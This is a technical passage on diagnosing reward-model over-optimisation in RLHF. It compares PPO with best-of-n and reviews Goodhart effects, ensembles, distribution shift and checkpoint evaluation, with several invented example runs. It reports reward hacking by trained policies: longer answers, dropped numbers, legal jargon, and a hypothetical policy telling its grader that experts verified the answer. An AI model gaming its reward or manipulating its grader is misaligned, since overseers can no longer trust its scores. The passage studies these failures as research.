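Comparing a trained policy with best-of-n at the same KL distance would be misleading, and often impossible. To reach a distance of 14 nats from the starting model, best-of-n would need more than three million answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 and reached only 10 nats. They also point out that a policy can change in ways that add KL distance without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance, the curves for PPO and best-of-n were much more alike.

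However, PPO at first had a lower gold reward than best-of-n for a given proxy reward, and later reached a higher peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that gold reward kept changing even while one algorithm held proxy reward nearly constant. A small shortfall against best-of-n is therefore weak evidence of a fault in PPO.

If people like the best-of-n answers and clearly dislike PPO's at the same proxy reward, PPO is a likely cause, though the same result can occur when PPO is working correctly. *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, reports that people preferred best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model gave only a slight improvement. One explanation in the paper is that reinforcement learning needs more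 tuning. Another is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the supervised model and best-of-n, which may have made it more reliable for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

A mismatch between the base models of the reward model and the policy can have the same effect. Malik and colleagues found that lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the effect. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model with low reward variance can train a policy very slowly even if it is excellent for best-of-n. Matching on proxy reward helps detect this case, because the slow policy will have gained little proxy reward.

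If people dislike both sets of answers, the cause is more likely to be the reward model or the evaluation. Testing several values of n also helps. If people like best-of-4 but dislike best-of-64, PPO can't have caused the decline. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) found a similar decline at large n in accuracy on mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

### Replacing the reward model with fresh human labels

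To test the reward model directly, a team can draw two answers per prompt from the final policy, ask people which is better, and count how often the reward model agrees. The same raters should also judge pairs from the starting model as a baseline, because pairs from a single model are usually harder to rank than the pairs used to measure the original 95%. If the reward model agrees with the raters much less often on the final policy's pairs, and the raters agree with each other about equally often on both sets, the reward model ranks the final policy's answers poorly.

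The team can also use the reward model to score the pairs from the original evaluation, which needs no new labels. The trained policy's responses will probably score higher in most pairs, since training raised that policy's scores. If they do, but the evaluators preferred the starting model, the reward model's scores conflict with the evaluators' choices. This doesn't show which of the two departs from the original raters' preferences.

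A reward model can have low accuracy on the final policy's answers without having caused the drop. A fault in PPO could have damaged the policy first, making it produce strange answers that no reward model of this kind had learned to judge.

### Bringing back the original raters and prompts

To test the evaluation, the team asks the people who labelled the preference data to compare the final policy with the starting model. They should use their original instructions and the same kind of prompts as before, but none from the reward model's training set. If the drop vanishes, the evaluation probably measures something that the preference data did not. Changing only the raters or only the prompts then shows which matters.

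Testing whether the drop has disappeared takes more data than detecting it did. A significant result and a non-significant one may differ only by chance, so the team has to test the difference between the two win rates. Detecting a 4-point difference with 80% power takes about 2,450 comparisons in each group.

Even if the drop disappears, the reward model may have caused it. The reward model may be accurate on the kinds of prompt it was trained on but inaccurate on those in the new evaluation. It may also have learned a weakness from the original raters, such as trusting answers that sound confident, in which case those raters would approve of a policy that exploits that weakness.

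### An invented run

This example and its numbers are invented. A team's reward model has 95% accuracy, but the policy trained with it wins 46% of 400 comparisons with the starting model. The team repeats the evaluation with 65 raters and 1,300 decisive comparisons, one per prompt and in random order. It then tries all three substitutions and tests one checkpoint that it chose in advance.

| Test | Judgements | Result |
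|---|---|---|
| Final policy against starting model | 1,300 | 45% wins |
| Checkpoint a third of the way through, against starting model | 1,300 | 54% wins |
| Best-of-16 against starting model | 1,300 | 57% wins |
| Reward model's agreement with people, starting model's answers | 600 | 74% |
| Reward model's agreement with people, final policy's answers | 600 | 58% |
| Final policy against starting model, original raters and prompts | 1,300 | 47% wins |

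Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or slightly more if individual raters lean towards one model. The drop is now more than three standard errors, so it is real. The checkpoint's result shows that training improved the model before making it worse.

PPO raised the average proxy reward by 1.8 standard deviations, so the team compared it with best-of-16, which raises it by about the same amount. Matching the final policy's distance from the starting model, 21 nats, would have taken more than three billion answers per prompt. Best-of-16 does 12 points better than PPO. This gap is six standard errors, which is far too large for chance and probably too large to be the usual difference between the methods.

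The fresh labels suggest that the reward model caused the drop. It agrees with raters less often on the final policy's answers than on the other set, by 16 percentage points, though raters agree with each other about equally often on both sets (75% and 73%).

The original raters also prefer the starting model, so a mismatch in the evaluation can't explain the whole drop, though it could explain part of it. The two groups' win rates differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 2 points.

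Two explanations are still plausible. PPO may have worked correctly and trained the policy to produce answers that the reward model misjudges, or faulty updates may have damaged the policy and made its answers hard to score. Both fit the good result for best-of-16 and the low agreement on the final policy's answers. Labelling answers from several checkpoints between the good one and the final one could help. If the reward model is the cause, its agreement should fall before the win rate does. The team could also retrain the reward model on the new labels and run PPO again with the same code. A good result would suggest that the old reward model was the cause, but a bad one would be inconclusive, because the new reward model might fail in the same way once the policy had changed again.

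## How does training against a reward model turn rare errors into worse answers?

A reward model can overrate a kind of answer so rare that it appears in no test pair. Reinforcement learning can still make such answers common. How common they become depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the reference model.

### A flaw in one answer out of 10,000

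Suppose that on every prompt, the reference model gives a flawed kind of answer with probability $p$ = 1/10,000. People rank these answers last, and the reward model ranks them first. A random pair contains exactly one flawed answer with probability

$$2p(1-p) \approx \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

The reward model can get every such pair wrong and lose only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. A test set of 2,000 pairs has a 67% chance of containing none of them.

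Now suppose training raises the probability of a flawed answer from $p$ to $q$. The way to do this with the least KL distance is to multiply the probability of every flawed answer by $q/p$ and that of every other answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios over the policy's own answers gives the KL distance:

$$KL = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For $q$ = 1/2, this is half of log 5,000 plus half of log 0.50005, or 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.9 nats. If the flaw had started at one in a billion, the distance would be 9.7 nats. The two main PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues moved further than both of these distances. If people always reject flawed answers and have no preference among the rest, a policy that gives flawed answers half the time wins 25% of comparisons with the reference model.

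Even a slight overrating by the reward model can make a rare flaw common. In the exact solution to the training objective, if all other answers score the same, an answer that scores $\Delta$ higher has its odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Raising a flawed answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 takes a $\Delta$ of $\beta \log 9{,}999$, or about $9.2\beta$. With $\beta$ = 0.05, that is 0.46 points, a gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives the flawed answer only a 61% chance of being preferred to another answer. In a real run, some good answers also score high and gain probability, so the flawed answer needs a larger advantage.

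Best-of-n may not expose a flaw this rare. A batch would need about 6,900 answers to have a 50% chance of containing a flawed one, and best-of-16 would pick a flawed answer 0.16% of the time. PPO also has to sample a flawed answer before it can reinforce it. With one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts, it would sample about three. But PPO can also reach the flaw gradually. If answers with a trace of the flaw are more common and score slightly better, each update makes answers closer to the full flaw more likely.

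### Four Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues discuss such failures using a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divided Goodhart's law into four effects.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when training selects for noise in the reward model's scores. If raters mislabel some pairs at random, the reward model will score some answers a little too high, and training will favour them. If the noise is independent and normal, this makes the gain in true reward smaller but can't turn it into a loss, as the earlier calculation showed.

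Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern that held in the training data breaks down outside it. For example, raters may have preferred answers that open with a sentence of sympathy to answers with none. A policy trained on their choices may then open with three paragraphs of sympathy, though the raters never judged such answers. This can lower true reward, and the formulas below put no limit on how far it can fall if optimisation continues. The flaw in the calculation above would be another example if it was too rare to appear in the reward model's training data.

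In causal Goodhart, the reward model rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so a reward model may learn to favour citations, and the policy can then add citations without improving its answers. Gao and colleagues expect this to behave much like noise, wasting training effort without making answers worse. But it can lower true reward if the feature is harmful, as invented citations are.

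In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates its score, for example by telling the grader that experts have verified the answer. This can also lower true reward. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could, and current models are far more capable than theirs.

### How true reward rises and falls

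Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on over-optimisation. Measuring the effect precisely would have taken a very large number of human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" reward model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

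Gold reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance and $R$ the gain in gold reward over the starting model. Two formulas fit the results well:

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so gold reward began to fall only after more optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for the smaller one.

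Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The gain peaks where the slope of its formula is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. The gain returns to zero at $d = a/b$, which is twice the value of $d$ at the peak and four times the KL distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The gain returns to zero at $\log d = a/b$. Adding 1 to $\log d$ multiplies $d$ by $e$, so the KL distance is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL distance at the peak.

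If $x$ is $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is $x(1 - \log x)$ for reinforcement learning and $x(2 - x)$ for best-of-n:

| KL distance, as a multiple of the peak's | Gain left, reinforcement learning | Gain left, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

On this curve, a policy trained to twice the ideal KL distance loses very little quality, and a policy becomes worse than its starting model only beyond seven times the ideal distance. A team whose policy loses to the starting model at a small KL distance should therefore consider other causes, such as a fault in PPO or evaluators whose preferences differ from those of the original raters.

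The rule has exceptions. The curve describes averages over many prompts, for proxies that were useful to begin with. In the invented South African example, the reward model scored the evasive paragraph much higher from the start, and 3.4 nats were enough to make the policy worse. If training makes most answers slightly worse and a few much better, the win rate can also drop below 50% while average quality is still above its starting level.

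### Evidence from people and later experiments

Gao and colleagues note that results with a gold reward model might not carry over to people. The best human evidence is still the rise and fall in labelers' preference that Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020. Their published samples from an over-optimised policy, about 250 nats from its starting model, show what kind of text the reward model scored highly. The summaries still give the gist of each post, but they repeat the same few broken phrases. Many end in "pls halp". In one, a man who wants to learn gymnastics "stubbornly postponees" it, and in another, a landlord does the same with a fridge repair.

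Yet reward models from this project could be very accurate on ordinary text. In 97% of cases, a later version scored the original summary higher than a copy with the participants' roles swapped. Such a test gives little evidence about how a reward model scores summaries full of "postponees", which the starting model would almost never write.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) considered even the summarisation result anecdotal and Gao and colleagues' study the only systematic one. Most later studies have also used models as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, none of which uses a separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement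 learning formula fitted these win rates well, and a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well.

The same pattern appears with a newer kind of reward, which comes from grading answers against a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

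*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges to train policies to write stories. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. Quality was measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess. One judge, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, agreed with the gold evaluator's labels 83.2% of the time. The policy trained with it peaked at 803 Elo and then fell to 501.

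A judge of the same size that gave only a verdict was less accurate, but the policy trained with it peaked at 961. In seven of eight such comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge had the higher peak. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods.

True reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, it got 141 wrong that it had originally got right, and 4 right that it had originally got wrong. Its answers had gained citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. This looks like causal Goodhart in which either a rewarded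 feature made the answers worse, or the policy gave up correct answers for ones that sounded more like a lawyer's.

### Plotting the curve for a real run

To check for over-optimisation, a team needs human ratings of at least five checkpoints, from early in training to the final policy. Spacing them evenly by the square root of KL distance makes sense because the formulas use that quantity. People compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, and the reward model scores the same answers. The team then plots the win rate against average proxy reward, and again against KL distance.

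When a model is over-optimised, the proxy reward typically rises throughout the run, while the win rate rises and then falls. This is easier to see when the actual win rate is compared with the one the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the reward model's scores, because the predicted rate keeps rising while the actual rate drops.

If proxy reward falls along with the win rate, this suggests that PPO is failing to optimize its objective. A win rate below 50% at every checkpoint is harder to interpret. The evaluators and the original raters may want different things, or the reward model may have had a large error that the policy exploited immediately, as may have happened with the legal model.

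The invented run from the previous section shows why two checkpoints aren't enough. Its win rate was 54% a third of the way through and 45% at the end, when the policy was 21 nats from the starting model. Suppose the earlier checkpoint was at 2.3 nats. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the win rates into reward gaps of 0.16 and −0.20, and the reinforcement learning formula passes through both points if $a$ = 0.162 and $b$ = 0.135. The peak would then be at 1.5 nats, with a win rate of 54%, and the policy would have become worse than the starting model at about 11 nats. A curve with two constants can always be fitted to two points, so these data can't test the result. Five checkpoints would leave three points to test it and, at 1,300 comparisons each, would take 6,500 judgements.

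The KL distance must be the total for a whole answer. *Better Call Reward* reports a logged KL of 0.007 nats at step 45. If that were the total, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the chance of a correct answer to about 6 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points in 30 steps, so the log probably shows an average per token. The total for an answer of several hundred tokens would then be hundreds of times larger.

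If the budget is too small for human raters, a model can replace them, but its training data matter. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated policies with both a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy reward models and PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking than the large reward model's did.

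It is also possible to forecast the start of the curve before any training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for a small KL distance, the gain in human rating is approximately

$$A\,d + B\,d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ is the proxy reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. This has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with $B$ in place of $-b$. The first constant depends on how well scores and ratings go together overall, which is roughly what pairwise accuracy measures. The second depends mainly on how people rate the answers whose scores are furthest from average. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy and the same early gains but start to level off at different points.

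Choi and colleagues estimate both constants from a few hundred items that several people have rated. Their forecasts beat simpler ones on held-out items, but in a trial with real DPO training, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting of the answers would have given. They also tested the forecasts only up to 0.1 nats, and PPO policies often go more than a hundred times further, so a forecast of this kind can't replace ratings of checkpoints.

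### Using an earlier checkpoint

Once the curve shows a peak, the quickest remedy is to use the checkpoint nearest to it. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing run, the peak was 302 Elo points above the final policy, so on the usual Elo scale the peak checkpoint would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. Rafailov and colleagues found that with loose KL constraints, the best policies often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

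An earlier checkpoint can't do better than the peak, and raising the peak requires a better reward model. Larger reward models and more preference data both help, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. Retraining on fresh human feedback also slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

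### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores for each answer are combined. If their errors differ, then when one model scores an answer too high, the others probably won't. Suppose five reward models all give an ordinary answer a score of 1. One gives a flawed answer 5 and the other four give it 0.5. The flawed answer's average is 1.4, so training on the average would still favour it. Using the lowest score instead gives it 0.5, below the ordinary answer's 1. An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The flawed answer's variance is 3.24, so a multiplier of 0.5 lowers its score to −0.22.

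Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained the five reward models in each ensemble on the same data with different random seeds, and in the main experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the plain average led to over-optimisation, but the lowest-score rule and the uncertainty penalty did not.

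With PPO, both rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final gold reward. Ensembles of four or five reward models did better than ensembles of three. Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three separate output layers performed about as well as three full models.

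Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, using different random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on test pairs, but two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 answers. Similar accuracy on ordinary pairs did not ensure that they agreed on the answers that selection favours.

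The ensembles helped because their members disagreed. In best-of-n tests on summaries, policies beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with one whose members didn't. In reinforcement learning, however, every ensemble remained vulnerable to errors that its members shared. On a helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave numbers out of its summaries. A policy trained for general quality doubled the length of its summaries, a common way of exploiting reward models.

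Adding more reward models doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the error variance of an ensemble's average as a fraction of one member's:

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho$$

Here $J$ is the number of members and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is 0.6, five members reduce the variance to 68% of one member's, and a hundred members reduce it only to 60%.

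Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement between members can't reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better and no member had made an error, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. An uncertainty penalty doesn't correct this error, because the members agree.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score, and derives an adjusted training reward from that distribution. This may treat uncertainty more consistently, but a reward model that is confidently wrong about lists would still show little uncertainty about them. Human ratings of the checkpoints can catch this error, so a team that trains against an ensemble still needs to collect them.

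## Is the reward model judging outputs unlike those it was trained on?

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers that an earlier model wrote. During reinforcement learning, it scores a policy that keeps changing. As the policy's answers grow less like the ones people compared, the scores may become unreliable, even if the reward model had no serious fault on its original data. This difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift. In RLHF, it can come from the answers, as the policy moves away from the reference model, or from the prompts, if reward model training and reinforcement learning use different sets of prompts.

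### Why more of the old data may not help

In this invented example, people care only about how detailed an answer is. The level of detail in the starting model's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People like a level of 1.16 best and always prefer whichever of two answers is closer to it. The reward model can learn only that more detail is better or that less is, so it can't represent a best level.

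Most of the starting model's answers have too little detail, so the reward model learns that more detail is better. This rule picks the preferred answer in 95% of pairs, and a larger training set would produce the same rule. The policy that exactly solves the training objective with this reward model has a higher average level of detail than the starting model, but the same spread around that average.

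| Policy's average level of detail | KL distance | Reward model's accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Policy's win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 95% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 nats | 83% | 61% |
| 1.16 | 0.7 nats | 50% | 67% |
| 2.33 | 2.7 nats | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5 nats | 0.5% | 32% |

Accuracy on the policy's own answers falls from the start, while the win rate is still rising. By the last row, the reward model ranks nearly every new pair wrongly, yet it would still score 95% on the original test. A reward model trained on pairs from that last policy would learn that less detail is better and rank 99.5% of them correctly.

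*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, argues that with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers, training finds the reward model's best approximation to human preferences on those answers. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, a different approximation will usually be best for the trained policy's answers, and more comparisons of the starting model's answers won't produce it. If it can, unlimited data is enough, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability and the data would eventually cover them all.

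Real reward models are far more flexible than the one in the example, so this error is probably smaller in practice. But real datasets are finite, so the reward model's scores for answers that the starting model rarely writes depend on how it extrapolates.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for the shift without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

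$$w = \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\;\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the old answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old model to write each answer in a pair, that pair gets a weight of nine. With these weights, the expected loss on the old pairs equals the unweighted expected loss on pairs from the current policy.

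But as the policy moves, a few pairs soon carry almost all the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of pairs divided by the average squared weight. In the invented example, 100,000 old pairs have an effective sample size of about 6,700 when the policy has moved 0.7 nats, and about two when it has moved 2.7.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language model experiments. They cap each ratio at 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. No pair can then weigh more than about 1.002, and a pair that has become $10^{17}$ times less probable still weighs 0.96, so the corrected loss is very close to the ordinary one.

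In their full method, they pause PPO after every 100,000 sampled answers to retrain the reward model with weights for the current policy. They also reset the value model and start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model. Shorter intervals gave worse final results, possibly because each new value model predicts badly at first.

They tested this on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The policy, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, had a win rate against the dataset's reference summaries of 17.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 62.9% after ordinary PPO. With the new method, the win rate was 71.4% after two rounds and 73.6% after three, which used the same number of sampled answers as ordinary PPO. All four figures are averages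 over three random seeds. On a chatbot task, three rounds gained only about three points with each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. None of these tests used human judges.

Much of the gain came from moving the KL reference. Ackermann and colleagues ran versions of PPO with only some of the changes, using one seed for each:

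| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value model reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The other 4.2 points come from comparing single runs, and the flattened weights barely change the loss, so they are weak evidence that reweighting helps language models. The evidence is stronger in the paper's small artificial problem, where retraining the reward model with the raw weights brought the policy close to the best possible result in three rounds.

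Moving the reference also loosens the KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ alone might have produced the same gain. A better-tuned $\beta$ did improve ordinary PPO, but the full method still performed better.

### A reward model built from a different model

A reward model can also be a poor match for the policy from the first step. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on one starting policy, the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. Twelve of the reward models were matched to the policy, meaning that they started from a Tülu 3 model and their training data covered the prompts that PPO used. The researchers deliberately made three of these twelve bad by flipping preferences in their training data. The scores in the last column come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

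| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO | Score with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Matched, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

PPO improved the policy by an average of 6.0 points with the nine good matched reward models, 3.7 with those trained on other prompts, and 1.5 with the Llama-based ones. Yet the Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers.

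The cleanest comparison is between three reward models trained on the same preference data with the same settings. Two started from the supervised Tülu model and scored 59.1 and 60.0 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained with them scored 60.3 and 59.5. The third started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored 69.4, but its policy scored only 56.4. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause this gap.

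The reason is unclear. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built from, or from its close relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama-like text instead of better answers, though nobody has tested whether this explains the PPO results. The effect of using different prompts is also hard to isolate because the answers differed too. The Tülu preference data include answers from the supervised Tülu model, and the other dataset probably doesn't.

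None of the mismatched reward models took the policy below its starting score. A mismatch of this kind may waste most of a training run, but these results don't show that it makes a policy worse. The results might miss such harm, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a late decline, and because benchmark tasks can miss changes that people dislike. The researchers advise using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from one's own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took 64 GPU hours per pass over the data, about a twelfth of the compute for one PPO run.

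### How large the error can become

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit on the damage from distribution shift. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on prompts and answers like those in its training data. Then the average proxy reward of a policy differs from its average true reward by at most

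$$C\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and answers from the training data. Equivalently, $C$ is the root-mean-square, over the training data, of how many times more probable each prompt and answer has become. It equals 1 if nothing has shifted. The proof writes the policy's average error as an average over the old data of the error times this probability ratio, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the result to $C\varepsilon$.

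Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most a factor for prompts times a factor for answers. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the reward model's prompts and 40% of PPO's, with the mix otherwise unchanged. The prompt factor is then

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 4^2 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2} = 1.4$$

The factor for answers can be much larger. By Jensen's inequality, $C$ is at least $e^{KL/2}$. One of the main PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues was at a distance of 14 nats, which makes $C$ over 1,000. The limit is then useful only if the reward model's original error was below 0.001, which is unrealistic for human preferences. So the theorem allows a very large error after long training, but we can't use it to predict how large the error will be in a given run.

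### Reward models that stay accurate

Some reward models remain reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on tasks with answer keys, so the researchers could check the reward against the key for all 25,600 answers sampled in each run. The reward stayed well calibrated throughout, and its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, this is an easier case than predicting human preference, because the right answer to such a task doesn't change with the policy's style.

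Wen and colleagues provide more direct counter-evidence. If distribution shift matters, a test on answers from the model being trained should predict results better than a test on answers from other models. In their experiments, this was true for PPO but not for best-of-n. For PPO, accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.65 with the results, compared with 0.61 for accuracy on RewardBench's original mixture. For best-of-n, the correlations were 0.64 for the model's own answers and 0.75 for the original mixture. Out of five sources of test answers, the model's own gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n.

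This is weak evidence about outdated reward models, because the answers apparently came from the language model before training had shifted its outputs. The reward models also differed mainly in how many training labels the researchers had flipped, and flipped labels lower accuracy on every kind of answer.

### Testing successive checkpoints

To find out whether a reward model has become less accurate as the language model changed during training, a team can extend the fresh-label test described earlier to the starting model and about four later checkpoints, all answering the same new prompts. The team should shuffle the pairs so that raters can't tell which checkpoint wrote each answer, then plot the reward model's agreement with the raters against KL distance.

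With 600 pairs per checkpoint, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of just under four percentage points. That is small enough to detect a large fall, such as the one from 74% to 58% in the invented run. Detecting a five-point fall between two checkpoints with 80% power takes about 1,300 pairs from each.

Training often makes a policy's answers more alike, so later pairs may simply be harder to rank. To allow for this, a second person can label some of the pairs from each checkpoint. If $q$ is the chance that a rater sides with the majority, calculated from rater agreement as before, and $a$ is the reward model's measured accuracy, then the reward model picks the majority's choice in a share

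$$m = \frac{a - (1 - q)}{2q - 1}$$

of pairs. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that the reward model's errors are independent of the rater's. In the invented run, raters agreed on 75% of the starting model's pairs and 73% of the final policy's, which gives 84% for the starting model and 62% for the final policy. Harder pairs therefore explain almost none of the fall.

A steady decline in accuracy that begins before the win rate peaks suggests staleness. If accuracy is already low on the starting model's answers, the reward model was never good at judging such pairs. If accuracy stays steady and then drops at a checkpoint where the answers are suddenly garbled, a fault in PPO is more likely.

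Score drift is an easier warning sign to check because it needs no labels. The team finds the score that only 1% of the reward model's training answers exceeded, then measures the share of the policy's answers that exceed it at each checkpoint. If the share is half, then half of the policy's answers score in a range where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Those answers may still deserve their scores, so the team can use drift to choose which checkpoints to label, but not to determine whether the reward model is wrong.

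### Fresh labels

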